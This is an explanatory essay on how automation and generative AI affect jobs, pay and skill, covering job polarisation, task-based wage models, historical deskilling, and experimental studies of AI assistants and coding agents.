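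Many rich countries polarised at the same time, which suggests a common cause, but they shared much besides computers. *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2009) therefore compared local labour markets within the US between 1980 and 2005. In places that had specialised in routine work, firms adopted information technology faster and less skilled workers moved into service jobs in larger numbers. Earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the pay distribution, and skilled workers moved in.

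Pay at the bottom rose along with employment in service jobs. An influx of displaced workers alone should have lowered pay, so demand for service workers must have grown too. Autor and Dorn attribute the growth in demand to consumers' taste for variety. When automation makes goods cheaper, people spend some of the savings on more restaurant meals and haircuts, which software cannot provide.

In the US, the workers who moved from middle-paid jobs to low-paid service jobs mostly had no degree. Graduates remained concentrated in professional, technical and managerial work.

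### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo asked a broader question: when does automation lower wages in general, and what stops machines from eventually taking everything? Their model again puts tasks on a line, this time running from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below a point I and people do the rest, so labour's share of national income is N − I and the wage is

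W = (N − I) × Y / L

When automation advances, I rises. In Autor's version of the equations, the effect on the log wage, per unit of tasks automated, is

−1/(N − I) + log(cost of labour in the task / cost of a machine in the task)

The negative term, the displacement effect, is the loss from having fewer tasks for the same number of workers. The positive term, the productivity effect, arises because cheaper production makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the tasks people still do.

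Suppose labour's share is 60% and machines take over another 1% of tasks. Displacement lowers wages by 1/0.6, or about 1.7%. If the machines are 30% cheaper than the workers they replace, the productivity effect adds back only about 0.4%, and wages fall by 1.3%. To leave wages unchanged, a machine would have to do the work for about a fifth of what a person costs. Economists call technologies that clear the bar for adoption but save little money "so-so" technologies, and these are the ones that hurt workers most. (The bar is so high partly because this version of the model holds the stock of machines fixed. Over time, firms can install more equipment, which makes the remaining workers more productive.)

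New tasks work in the opposite direction, through the reinstatement effect. When N rises, people get work that did not exist before, and wages rise by 1/(N − I) per unit of new tasks, plus a productivity gain. Labour's share of income is stable only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

Autor and co-authors tracked the job titles that the US Census Bureau added to its lists each decade, such as airplane designer in 1950 and sommelier in 2010. More than 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, the new work for people without degrees was mostly in construction, transport, factories, offices and sales. After 1980, it was mostly in low-paid personal services. So middle-paid work shrank both because machines took over some of it and because less new work replaced what was lost.

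Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation and new tasks were roughly in balance in the US from 1950 to 1987, and that automation outpaced new tasks from 1987 to 2017. They inferred this from changes in labour's share of income in each industry. That share can also fall for other reasons, such as when a few firms dominate an industry and raise their profit margins. In *Unpacking Skill Bias* (2020), they report that automation raised industries' demand for skill both before and after 1987, while new tasks lowered it before 1987 and raised it afterwards. On this account, the skill bias of recent decades comes partly from a change in the kind of new work being created.

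### How much inequality is due to automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo have also estimated how much automation contributed to wage inequality. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the US. They then measured each group's exposure to the automation of routine tasks, based on its members' occupations and industries in 1980. Using 1980 jobs avoids a problem in the occupation data, where a clerk who loses a job and becomes a cleaner no longer counts in the clerks' average.

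The more exposed a group of workers was to automation, the worse its real wages did between 1980 and 2016. Autor reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation 50 to 70% of the rise in inequality between these groups, and the entire fall in the real wages of men who did not finish high school. Most workers' real earnings rose over the period, and nearly all those whose earnings fell had a high school education or less.

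The estimate covers only inequality between groups, so it leaves out pay gaps between people of the same age, sex, race and education, which make up a large part of total inequality. It also depends on the researchers having separated automation from everything else that affected the same people after 1980. Exposure did not predict wage changes between 1950 and 1980, which is good evidence that the exposed groups were not already on a downward path. But this does less to rule out the effects of falling union membership, the declining real minimum wage and import competition, all of which hurt less-educated men in the same decades as computers did.

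### Objections to the polarisation account

Pay did not consistently follow employment. If demand had shifted from the middle to both ends, one might expect wages to have grown fastest at the ends. In Britain, the low-paid fell further behind the median while their share of jobs grew. In the US between 1980 and 2005, wages grew faster at both ends than in the middle, which is part of what Autor and Dorn set out to explain.

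Autor replies that the task model does not require wages at the bottom to rise, because people who would have become clerks take service jobs instead and hold pay down there. Most adults can also learn to clean rooms or wait at tables fairly quickly, so wages in these jobs seldom rise much even when demand does. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any path of wages at the bottom. The data can test the prediction that workers who would have done routine jobs lose ground to everyone else, which is why the evidence on the 500 groups is so important. This prediction still allows pay to rise for those who keep a routine job if software takes the easier part of their work, as happened to the bookkeepers.

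In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), written for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to American unions, Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt objected to using occupations to explain wage inequality at all. They found little connection between how fast an occupation grew in a decade and how fast its pay grew. Most of the growth in wage inequality took place inside occupations, such as between one accountant and another, and a theory about the shrinking middle does little to explain it. Acemoglu and Autor, by contrast, found that occupation had become a better predictor of pay over time. Both findings can be true, because occupation can explain more than it used to and still leave most of the variation in pay unexplained. But Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt are right that polarisation explains at most part of inequality, and the 2003 study strengthens their case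 by finding that so much task change happened inside occupations.

Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn questioned whether American employment polarised at all. In *Has US Employment Really Polarized?* (2022), they sorted individual workers, rather than occupations, into bands by real hourly wage, with the same thresholds every year. Since 1973, the share of workers in the middle had fallen, the share at the top had risen strongly, and the share at the bottom had fallen slightly. They also argued that the earlier growth of low-wage occupations was an artefact of changes in how the government classified jobs.

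Their wage bands measure something slightly different, since the bottom band shrinks if cleaners' real pay rises past a fixed threshold, even when there are as many cleaners as ever. The complaint about classification is harder to dismiss. The occupation codes changed so much between the 1970 and 1980 censuses that Autor, Levy and Murnane could not match the two lists directly, and had to rely on a sample of 122,141 people whose jobs had been coded both ways. But polarisation in Britain and the rest of Europe does not depend on the American codes. Both kinds of American data also show the decline of the middle, which is the part that automation is supposed to explain, though the growth at the bottom is much less certain.

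Trade is a rival explanation for the lost jobs. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, treats foreign workers and machines as alternative ways of getting a task done. In the task model, sending invoices abroad has the same effect on local clerks as buying software, so the two are hard to tell apart in wage data. Acemoglu and Autor found that once they knew a job's tasks, a measure of how easily the job could move abroad did little more to explain wages. Several other studies got similar results, though Acemoglu and Autor called the conclusion provisional because the measures are so poor. Offshoring of tasks is also only one form of trade. Competition from Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s shrank American manufacturing employment and slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit. Some of the loss of middle-paid factory work therefore has little to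 do with computers.

### The American pattern after 2000

The U shape may have lasted only a few decades. Deming (2015) found that between 2000 and 2012, routine employment fell all the way up to the 80th percentile of the skill distribution, and jobs above that level grew much more slowly than in the 1990s.

In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers (2025) studied more than a century of the American job market and concluded that it is no longer polarising. Low-paid and middle-paid occupations now make up a smaller share of employment, and high-paid employment has grown. The growth of low-paid service jobs has stalled. Retail sales employment fell by 25% in a decade, probably because of online shopping. The share of workers in science, technology and engineering jobs has risen by more than half since 2010.

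This pattern is closer to what skill-biased technological change predicts than to polarisation. The task model can produce it if machines or websites take over work further down the pay scale, as online shops did with selling. But then "routine" and "middle-paid" no longer describe the same jobs. Acemoglu and Autor took the link between the two from the data of their time, so it has to be checked again for each new technology.

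## Why automation deskills some jobs and upskills others

The task model predicts which work machines will take over from people, but not whether the job that remains will be harder or easier. In the 1970s and 1980s, an influential school of thought held that employers generally simplify work because simple work is cheaper and easier to control.

### Braverman on skill and control

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the classic statement of this view. Its main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In the 1880s, Taylor was gang boss over the lathe machinists at the Midvale Steel Works. They had agreed to turn out about a third of what they could, because employers tended to cut the rate per piece when output rose. Taylor spent two or three years forcing them to work faster. He estimated that the workmen's combined knowledge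 and skill was ten times his own, and concluded that he could not control people who knew the job so much better than he did.

Taylor's remedy was to collect the machinists' knowledge. Turning metal on a lathe involved 12 variables, such as the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. Over 26 years, Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. The machinists then had to follow instructions instead of their own judgement. Taylor had turned their tacit knowledge into codified knowledge that management owned.

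Braverman saw this separation of planning from doing as the basis of all modern management, in offices as well as factories. Workers who only carry out instructions need less training and are easier to replace. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman himself thought it too crude to say that capitalism makes all work steadily simpler, though readers often reduce his book to that claim. Managers could use Taylor's method to remove skill from a job at any level of technology, and machinery gave them another means of control.

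Most critics accepted that employers had an interest in deskilling but disputed how far it went. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, reports that some argued that local conditions, such as the labour market and the balance of power in a workplace, often weaken the trend towards deskilling. Others denied that there was any single trend, because managers can design the same job in several ways. Adler suggested that deskilling might be a series of local, short-term episodes within a long-run rise in skill. Taylor's writings are good evidence of what some managers wanted, but deciding between these positions requires evidence of what happened to jobs.

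### Artisans, factory hands and weavers

Nineteenth-century American manufacturing is the strongest case for deskilling. From the 1820s, factories began to displace workshops in which a skilled artisan made a whole article, and the change sped up as steam power spread after 1850. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) used an 1899 US Department of Labor study that compared hand and machine methods of production. They found that powered machinery reduced skill but accounted for only 7 to 15% of the deskilling in their sample. A larger part came from the division of labour, as bigger workplaces split the work among more people.

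This supports Braverman's emphasis on how employers organise work. It doesn't show that they organised it this way to gain control, since a worker who repeats one step all day also tends to do it faster.

According to *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, artisans' share of manufacturing jobs fell in the nineteenth century while the shares of white-collar staff and of low-skilled operatives and labourers grew, much as in the job polarisation of recent decades. In the economy as a whole, however, the share of low-skilled jobs fell from 1850 onwards and the share of high-skilled jobs rose. Many factory workers would presumably have been farm labourers otherwise, so a factory job could be a step up for the person who took it even if it required less skill than an artisan's.

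Later machinery had the opposite effect within factories. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that electricity and automatic machinery removed much of the work operatives had done carrying materials and feeding machines. Factories still needed mechanics to keep the machines running, and those mechanics needed more schooling.

Skill can also return to a job that machines have simplified. In the New England cotton mills studied by the economist James Bessen, power looms automated about 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth over the nineteenth century, but cloth became so cheap and demand grew so much that the number of weavers rose. Hand-weaving skills were of little use in a mill, but new weavers needed months on the mill floor to learn to tend several looms at once and catch each broken thread before it spoiled the cloth. By Bessen's account, their pay took decades to reflect this skill,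 partly because experience had little market value until many mills used similar looms and would compete for experienced weavers.

### The expertise framework

Automation removed the hard parts of the artisans' work but the easy parts of the later factory workforce's. Autor and Thompson's model of this difference rests on two assumptions.

- **Expertise is hierarchical.** People who can do a difficult task can do all the easier ones, but the reverse is not true. An accountant can stack shelves, but most shelf stackers could not do an accountant's work.
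- **Tasks come in bundles.** Everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Professionals file their own expense claims, for instance, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

In the earlier task model, by contrast, employers can hand each task separately to whoever does it most cheaply.

Under these assumptions, workers can enter a job only if they can do its hardest remaining task. If software takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones and produce more. Nobody new qualifies, so the existing workers' pay rises. If software takes over the hardest tasks, people who could not do them before can enter the occupation, so employment grows and pay falls.

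In the formal version, a worker with expertise e, a number between 0 and 1, can do any task of difficulty up to e. Machines can do expert tasks of difficulty up to I. Each occupation takes its number, φ, from its hardest task. It consists of expert tasks from 0 to φ, plus an amount θ(1 − φ) of generic tasks, which any person can do and no machine can. Machines' share of the work is

α = min(φ, I) / [φ + θ(1 − φ)]

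Only workers with e of at least φ can enter the occupation while I is below φ. Once I reaches φ, anyone can enter. The comparison of two occupations below uses θ = 1.5.

| Machines can do tasks up to | Occupation 0.6: machine share | Who can enter | Occupation 0.8: machine share | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | Top 40% of workers | 27% | Top 20% |
| 0.5 | 42% | Top 40% | 45% | Top 20% |
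| 0.6 | 50% | Everyone | 55% | Top 20% |

Pay rises in both occupations until I reaches 0.6. Pay in the first occupation then drops suddenly to the level of unskilled work, while pay in the second keeps rising. Before that point, the two occupations have almost the same share of tasks automated and almost the same trend in pay, so rising pay is not a sign that an occupation is safe. In this model, automation always raises total output and always makes somebody worse off.

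In the formal model, automating an occupation's easy tasks leaves its number of workers unchanged, so the predicted fall in employment is only relative to newly opened occupations. A real office could cut jobs outright if its clerks divided up the work, because a clerk who handled the ledger and passed unusual cases to a colleague would have nothing left to do. The model's bundling assumption rules out this division of work.

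### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used the words in official task descriptions. People who often discuss something that outsiders rarely discuss tend to invent a short word for it. Economists, for example, say "elasticity" instead of a whole phrase. A word that is rare in general use and nearly always appears in the same field therefore probably marks specialised knowledge. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is much weaker evidence of expertise.

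An existing index for educators captures both properties:

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀U + 4)

U is how often a word appears per million words of school and college reading, reduced if the word appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract each score from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise, then average the results over the words in each task and then over the tasks in each occupation. To limit errors from everyday words that are rare in print, such as "mop", they adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

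They then rescaled the results so that the average worker's occupation in 1980 scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Janitors scored −1.23, proofreaders −0.41 and electricians 0.91. An extra standard deviation of expertise was associated with 16 log points more pay in 1980 and 31 in 2018. Among occupations with similar education, the figures were 14 and 17, so the score is not just a proxy for schooling.

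Some of the scores are odd. Dental assistants score 2.11 and computer scientists 1.33, but dental assistants earn less than half as much. Among managers, higher-scoring occupations tend to be paid less, probably because officials describe senior jobs in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Comparing each occupation with itself over time should remove some of these errors.

That comparison required matching the tasks in the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 edition of O*NET, which almost never use the same words. Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each task description into a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a task as retained if the other year's list had a task within a set distance, which they chose after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They classed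 unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as added.

For example, file clerks' tasks in 1977 had an average expertise score of 0.22. About 13% of these tasks, such as operating a keypunch machine, later disappeared. The lost tasks had an average score of −1.55, so removing them raised the job's score by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or 0.23. New tasks, such as typing file numbers into a computer, scored very low and reduced the job's score by 0.28, so its expertise hardly changed overall.

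### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson applied this method to 303 occupations covering nearly all US civilian employment, and related the changes in tasks to changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. Their main estimates, shown below, compare occupations within the same broad category.

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
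| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

In the model, a rise in the expertise an occupation requires acts like a fall in the supply of qualified workers, so pay rises and employment falls. An additional task acts like a rise in demand, so both rise. As the model predicts, pay rose when occupations lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and fell when they lost hard tasks or gained easy ones.

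The effects are statistically significant, but the change in expertise alone accounts for under 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. The employment result comes almost entirely from tasks that occupations lost. For tasks they gained, the estimate has the expected sign, but its standard error is more than twice its size.

Something else could affect both an occupation's expertise and its pay, so Autor and Thompson ran a further test using routine tasks. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the 1977 tasks, and it labelled half of them routine. Two thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of the tasks that were new in 2018. Autor and Thompson then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost every routine task. Expertise would rise where the routine tasks had been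 the easy part of the job and fall where they had been the hard part. Pay later rose in the occupations with a predicted rise in expertise relative to those with a predicted fall.

This helps to explain why pay in routine occupations did not consistently fall along with employment, one of the objections to the polarisation account.

The employment result in this test depends on which occupations are included. With all of them, the estimated effect is −0.016 with a standard error of 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Autor and Thompson drop four occupations (telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators), it becomes −0.164 and highly significant. They explain that employment in these jobs collapsed because of automation and trade, and acknowledge that such cases run counter to a model in which every occupation keeps some tasks that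 only people can do. The test also leaves out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because all their tasks were routine and none were left to score. The framework therefore applies mainly to occupations that survive automation.

### The two clerks compared

Autor and Thompson's leading example pairs bookkeepers and accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
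|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks were paid more than bookkeepers. Part of the inventory clerks' job was to check goods against specifications, compile inventories and work out prices. Computers took over much of this, leaving mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which most adults can learn quickly. For bookkeepers, by contrast, computers took over the simpler part of the work.

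We can use the equations from the opening section to test how much of this is due to supply. Inventory clerks' pay fell while their numbers grew, so the supply of them must have grown. Relative to the average occupation, their employment rose by 0.61 in logs and their pay fell by 0.32. In the equations, η is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. If η is 0.61/0.32, or about 1.9, which is plausible, then demand for clerks kept pace with demand for other jobs, and the influx of new workers explains the changes in their relative pay and employment.

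As the opening section showed, demand for bookkeepers very probably fell relative to demand for other workers. With η at 1.9, it fell by about 40%, so rising expertise can explain bookkeepers' higher pay but not most of the lost jobs.

### When employers split the job

The bundling assumption is the part of the framework most open to challenge. Autor and Thompson take the bundles as given and suggest that handing work back and forth usually costs more than it saves. But if Atack and his co-authors are right, splitting jobs was the main cause of deskilling in nineteenth-century manufacturing. Taylor's planning office was a way of splitting them deliberately. An employer whose software now keeps the ledger could pass the difficult cases to an accountant and pay someone a lower wage to scan the receipts, instead of keeping fewer, more expert bookkeepers.

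In that case, the effect on the bookkeeper depends on the employer's decision as well as the technology, which is close to what Braverman's critics said about job design. It is hard to tell from four decades of occupational data whether a job's easy tasks went to a machine or to a lower-paid colleague with a different title. The framework is probably most reliable where tasks are hard to separate, as when a nurse talks with a patient while examining them.

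### Experienced workers with outdated skills

Autor and Thompson tried to separate raises for existing workers from changes in who does the job, but their data were not precise enough. Separating the two requires records that follow individual workers.

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) used American social security records of workers aged 25 to 55, linked to survey data on their occupations, with about 2.8 million annual observations between 1981 and 2016. It measured technology by "breakthrough" patents, the tenth of patents that differed most from earlier ones while resembling later ones, and compared the wording of each patent with the wording of each occupation's tasks. A patent that resembled an occupation's routine tasks counted as labour-saving for it, and one that resembled its non-routine tasks counted as labour-augmenting.

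The same invention can augment labour in one occupation and save it in another. The patent for a method of copying DNA, for example, is classified as labour-augmenting for biochemists, who could do more with it, and as labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

Labour-saving patents hurt workers of all kinds. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure lowered a worker's earnings over the next five years by 2.2 to 2.9%, with no clear difference by age, education or previous pay. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth dropped by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. More than half of the loss came from workers who changed employers and took a large pay cut, many of whom had probably lost their jobs. Average pay in the affected jobs fell by only about 0.4% over the same period, so it reflects little of what individual workers lost.

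The same increase in exposure to labour-augmenting patents raised the total wages employers paid in an affected occupation and industry by 9.1% over a decade, almost entirely by adding jobs. Yet workers who already held such jobs earned 1 to 1.7% less over five years, while new entrants earned 2.4 to 4.1% more than comparable existing workers had. The losses fell on older and better-paid workers. Those in the top 5% of pay for their job lost 4.6%, while those below the median lost nothing.

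Kogan and colleagues attribute this to vintage-specific skill, meaning skill tied to one generation of technology. A new tool makes the work more valuable but experience with the old tool less valuable, so the most experienced workers have the most to lose. Other research they cite fits this explanation. In science and engineering jobs, where the skills employers ask for change quickly, the wage premium shrinks as workers age. French workers who started out in information technology during the 1990s boom later earned much less than those who started in other industries.

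Technological change can leave experienced workers worse than newcomers at some tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Autor and Thompson's assumption that expertise is hierarchical, so that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can. A draughtsman with 20 years at the drawing board may know far more about buildings than a recent graduate but be worse at computer-aided design. An occupation can therefore become more expert while its most experienced members fall behind because the technology has changed, rather than because they have lost abilities through lack of practice.

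The evidence for labour-augmenting technology is less secure than the evidence for labour-saving technology. Firms might develop new tools in response to trends in pay, so Kogan and colleagues also predicted each job's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The losses from labour-saving patents persisted. Those from labour-augmenting patents were of similar size but no longer statistically significant for existing workers as a whole, although the differences by age and pay remained. Patents also show only roughly when firms began to use a technology. The comparison with new entrants relies on about 57,500 observations, and people who move into a growing occupation may be unusually able. These entrants had switched from other industries, so the result does not cover people starting their first job.

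## Whether generative AI helps beginners or experts more

In the patent data, new tools raised demand for an occupation while its best-paid workers lost ground. Similarly, in the first experiments with generative AI, the newest and weakest workers within a job gained most. These experiments tested early tools, from 2020 to 2024, that suggested text or code to a person. Results are more mixed in studies of experienced programmers and of systems that carry out whole tasks.

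### An early assistant in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small firms' technical questions by text chat for an American business software company. In autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, the company began giving them an assistant that ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It read each chat and suggested replies and relevant technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38%.

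The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly because only two people could train the agents to use it. The economists compared each agent's output before and after getting access, and accounted for other changes over time by tracking colleagues who didn't have access. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to 2.27. Customer satisfaction didn't change on average.

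"Generative AI at Work", by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, studied customer-support agents who were given an AI assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved around 30% more issues an hour, and the weakest fifth resolved 36% more. The strongest fifth and agents with more than a year in the job did not get faster. Agents who had the tool from their first day resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The study had no data on hiring or wages, and a firm whose beginners become more productive may still hire fewer of them.

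The assistant probably worked by passing on the habits of the best agents. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled by how well they had gone, and flagged those of agents the company rated as top performers. Good support agents tend to ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, and they know how to calm angry customers. New agents who followed the assistant's suggestions were in effect using this tacit knowledge, while experienced agents received suggestions similar to what they already did.

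Several other results fit this explanation. With the tool, the similarity between weak and strong agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical meaning, and the weak agents' messages changed more. The tool saved agents 15% of their time on the kinds of problem they had met least often and 10% on the most familiar ones. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained nearly 25%, against 10% for those who followed the fewest, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

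When the assistant crashed, agents who had used it for only a month were little faster than before they had it. After three months, agents handled chats faster even during a crash, and the improvement came from those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests they had learned something, but crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy. Later tests give fuller evidence of what people can do once they lose the tool.

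The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. They still followed more suggestions over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a good one. The company also used their chats to train later versions of the assistant, so the assistant could eventually get worse for everyone if these agents contribute fewer replies of their own.

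Agents who perform poorly in one month have partly had bad luck and would have improved anyway, which could exaggerate the levelling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found no strong sign of it. A larger trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, deals with the problem more directly, because the company chose at random who got access. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 Alibaba customer service agents with less than a year in the job, over four weeks in early 2024. The assistant used Alibaba's own Qwen models to diagnose the customer's problem and propose a solution.

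Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but just as many came back within three days with the same problem, so agents were not solving more problems. Agents with low earlier ratings gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents were handling several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning and replied more slowly. The gap between agents therefore narrowed partly because the top agents did worse.

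### Writers, consultants and programmers

Experiments in other kinds of office work gave similar results. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals, such as marketers and human resources staff, to write short documents typical of their jobs. ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40% and raised quality, as judged by other professionals, by about 18%. People who had written poorly without it improved most.

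Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors ran an experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks such as devising and marketing a new product, consultants who had scored below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%. The researchers also set a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the obvious reading of the figures conflicted with details in interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. The researchers called the uneven boundary between tasks the model did well and tasks it did badly a "jagged frontier".

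Early evidence on programmers concerns GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as someone types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelance site Upwork in spring 2022 to write a simple web server, and gave a random half of them Copilot. Copilot users finished 55.8% faster, and the less experienced among them gained more. Zheyuan Cui and co-authors then ran trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), output rose by 26% on average, mostly among juniors, while seniors who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

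The web server task was a small, self-contained exercise with automatic tests that showed programmers when they had finished, so it shows little about ordinary jobs. The company trials used real work but counted outputs such as pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for approval, and a programmer with an AI tool might split the same work into more bundles. The pattern by experience is more convincing than the size of the average gain because it recurs across experiments with different tasks and measures.

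### Programmers who knew their projects well

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, avoided the counting problem by fixing the tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, each lasting about two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

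The programmers in METR's study took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and AI specialists whom METR consulted had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

METR's trial, often cited as evidence that AI does little for experts, tested early-2025 tools on programmers who were especially hard to help. More than half of them had never used Cursor. METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and estimated that ten of the original programmers now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

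METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI.

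Surveys give much larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers, managers and other technical workers about their work that spring. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value could plausibly rise less than speed, since people also use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. People also tend to overestimate their gains. METR reviewed seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that the gain was overstated in the two cases where it could inspect the finished work.

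Another estimate uses the volume of code written at Anthropic, where each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, asks how much extra research this represents. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of a researcher's time that used to go on coding, a standard model gives

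increase in output = M^β

With M at 8 and β at a half, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The factor is much lower than 8 because, in the model, AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI also writes more code to do the same thing, the factor could be about 2. Even a doubling would be a large gain for highly skilled people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly helps beginners.

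The METR trials recruited only experienced programmers, so they cannot show whether beginners would have gained more. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, includes studies that compare the two groups. Juniors appear to gain more in five of them. For seniors, some studies find smaller gains or none, one finds a loss, and one finds that only experienced programmers benefit. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 96 Google engineers, found that AI saved about 21% of the time on a complex task, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

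### Agents that do whole tasks

An assistant such as Copilot proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. An AI agent takes an instruction, works through the files, runs tests and returns a finished change. The agent's user has to describe the job well and judge a large piece of work they didn't write, much as a manager does.

Researchers have been slow to study how AI agents affect people with different levels of skill. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the well-known productivity experiments all tested tools that came before agents. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) also found a lack of evidence on how programmers with different levels of experience work with agents.

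The available studies mostly describe how experienced people work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 observed work sessions and a survey of 99 programmers with at least three years' experience. The programmers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and supervised them closely. They liked using agents for repetitive or straightforward work but kept them away from complex tasks and a product's core logic. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so experienced programmers may now delegate more, but the study shows that much of their skill went into deciding what to delegate.

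Checking AI-written code is hard even when a program has automatic tests. In a study described in *Notes*, METR's collection of shorter research reports, METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review test-passing code written by recent AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, whereas a beginner who relied on the tests would have submitted all of it.

Skill at using agents also matters separately from skill at the job. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) studied a company's engineers as they tried out agents on two days, and identified inexperience with agents as a major reason for disappointing results. By the second day, the gap between work done with and without agents had narrowed for code quality and readability, but most of the gap in whether the code worked remained.

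### When AI levels and when it rewards expertise

Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, propose that who benefits more depends on the task, which could reconcile these results. When a fixed kind of request produces output that is easy to judge, they argue, AI is a "leveler" that helps beginners catch up with experts. When the user has to keep adapting the instructions and the output takes effort to evaluate, AI is a "multiplier" that makes expertise more valuable. The proposal comes from a firm that sells training in judgement, and the three studies it interprets (on support agents, writers and consultants) all found levelling, so it needs testing against other evidence.

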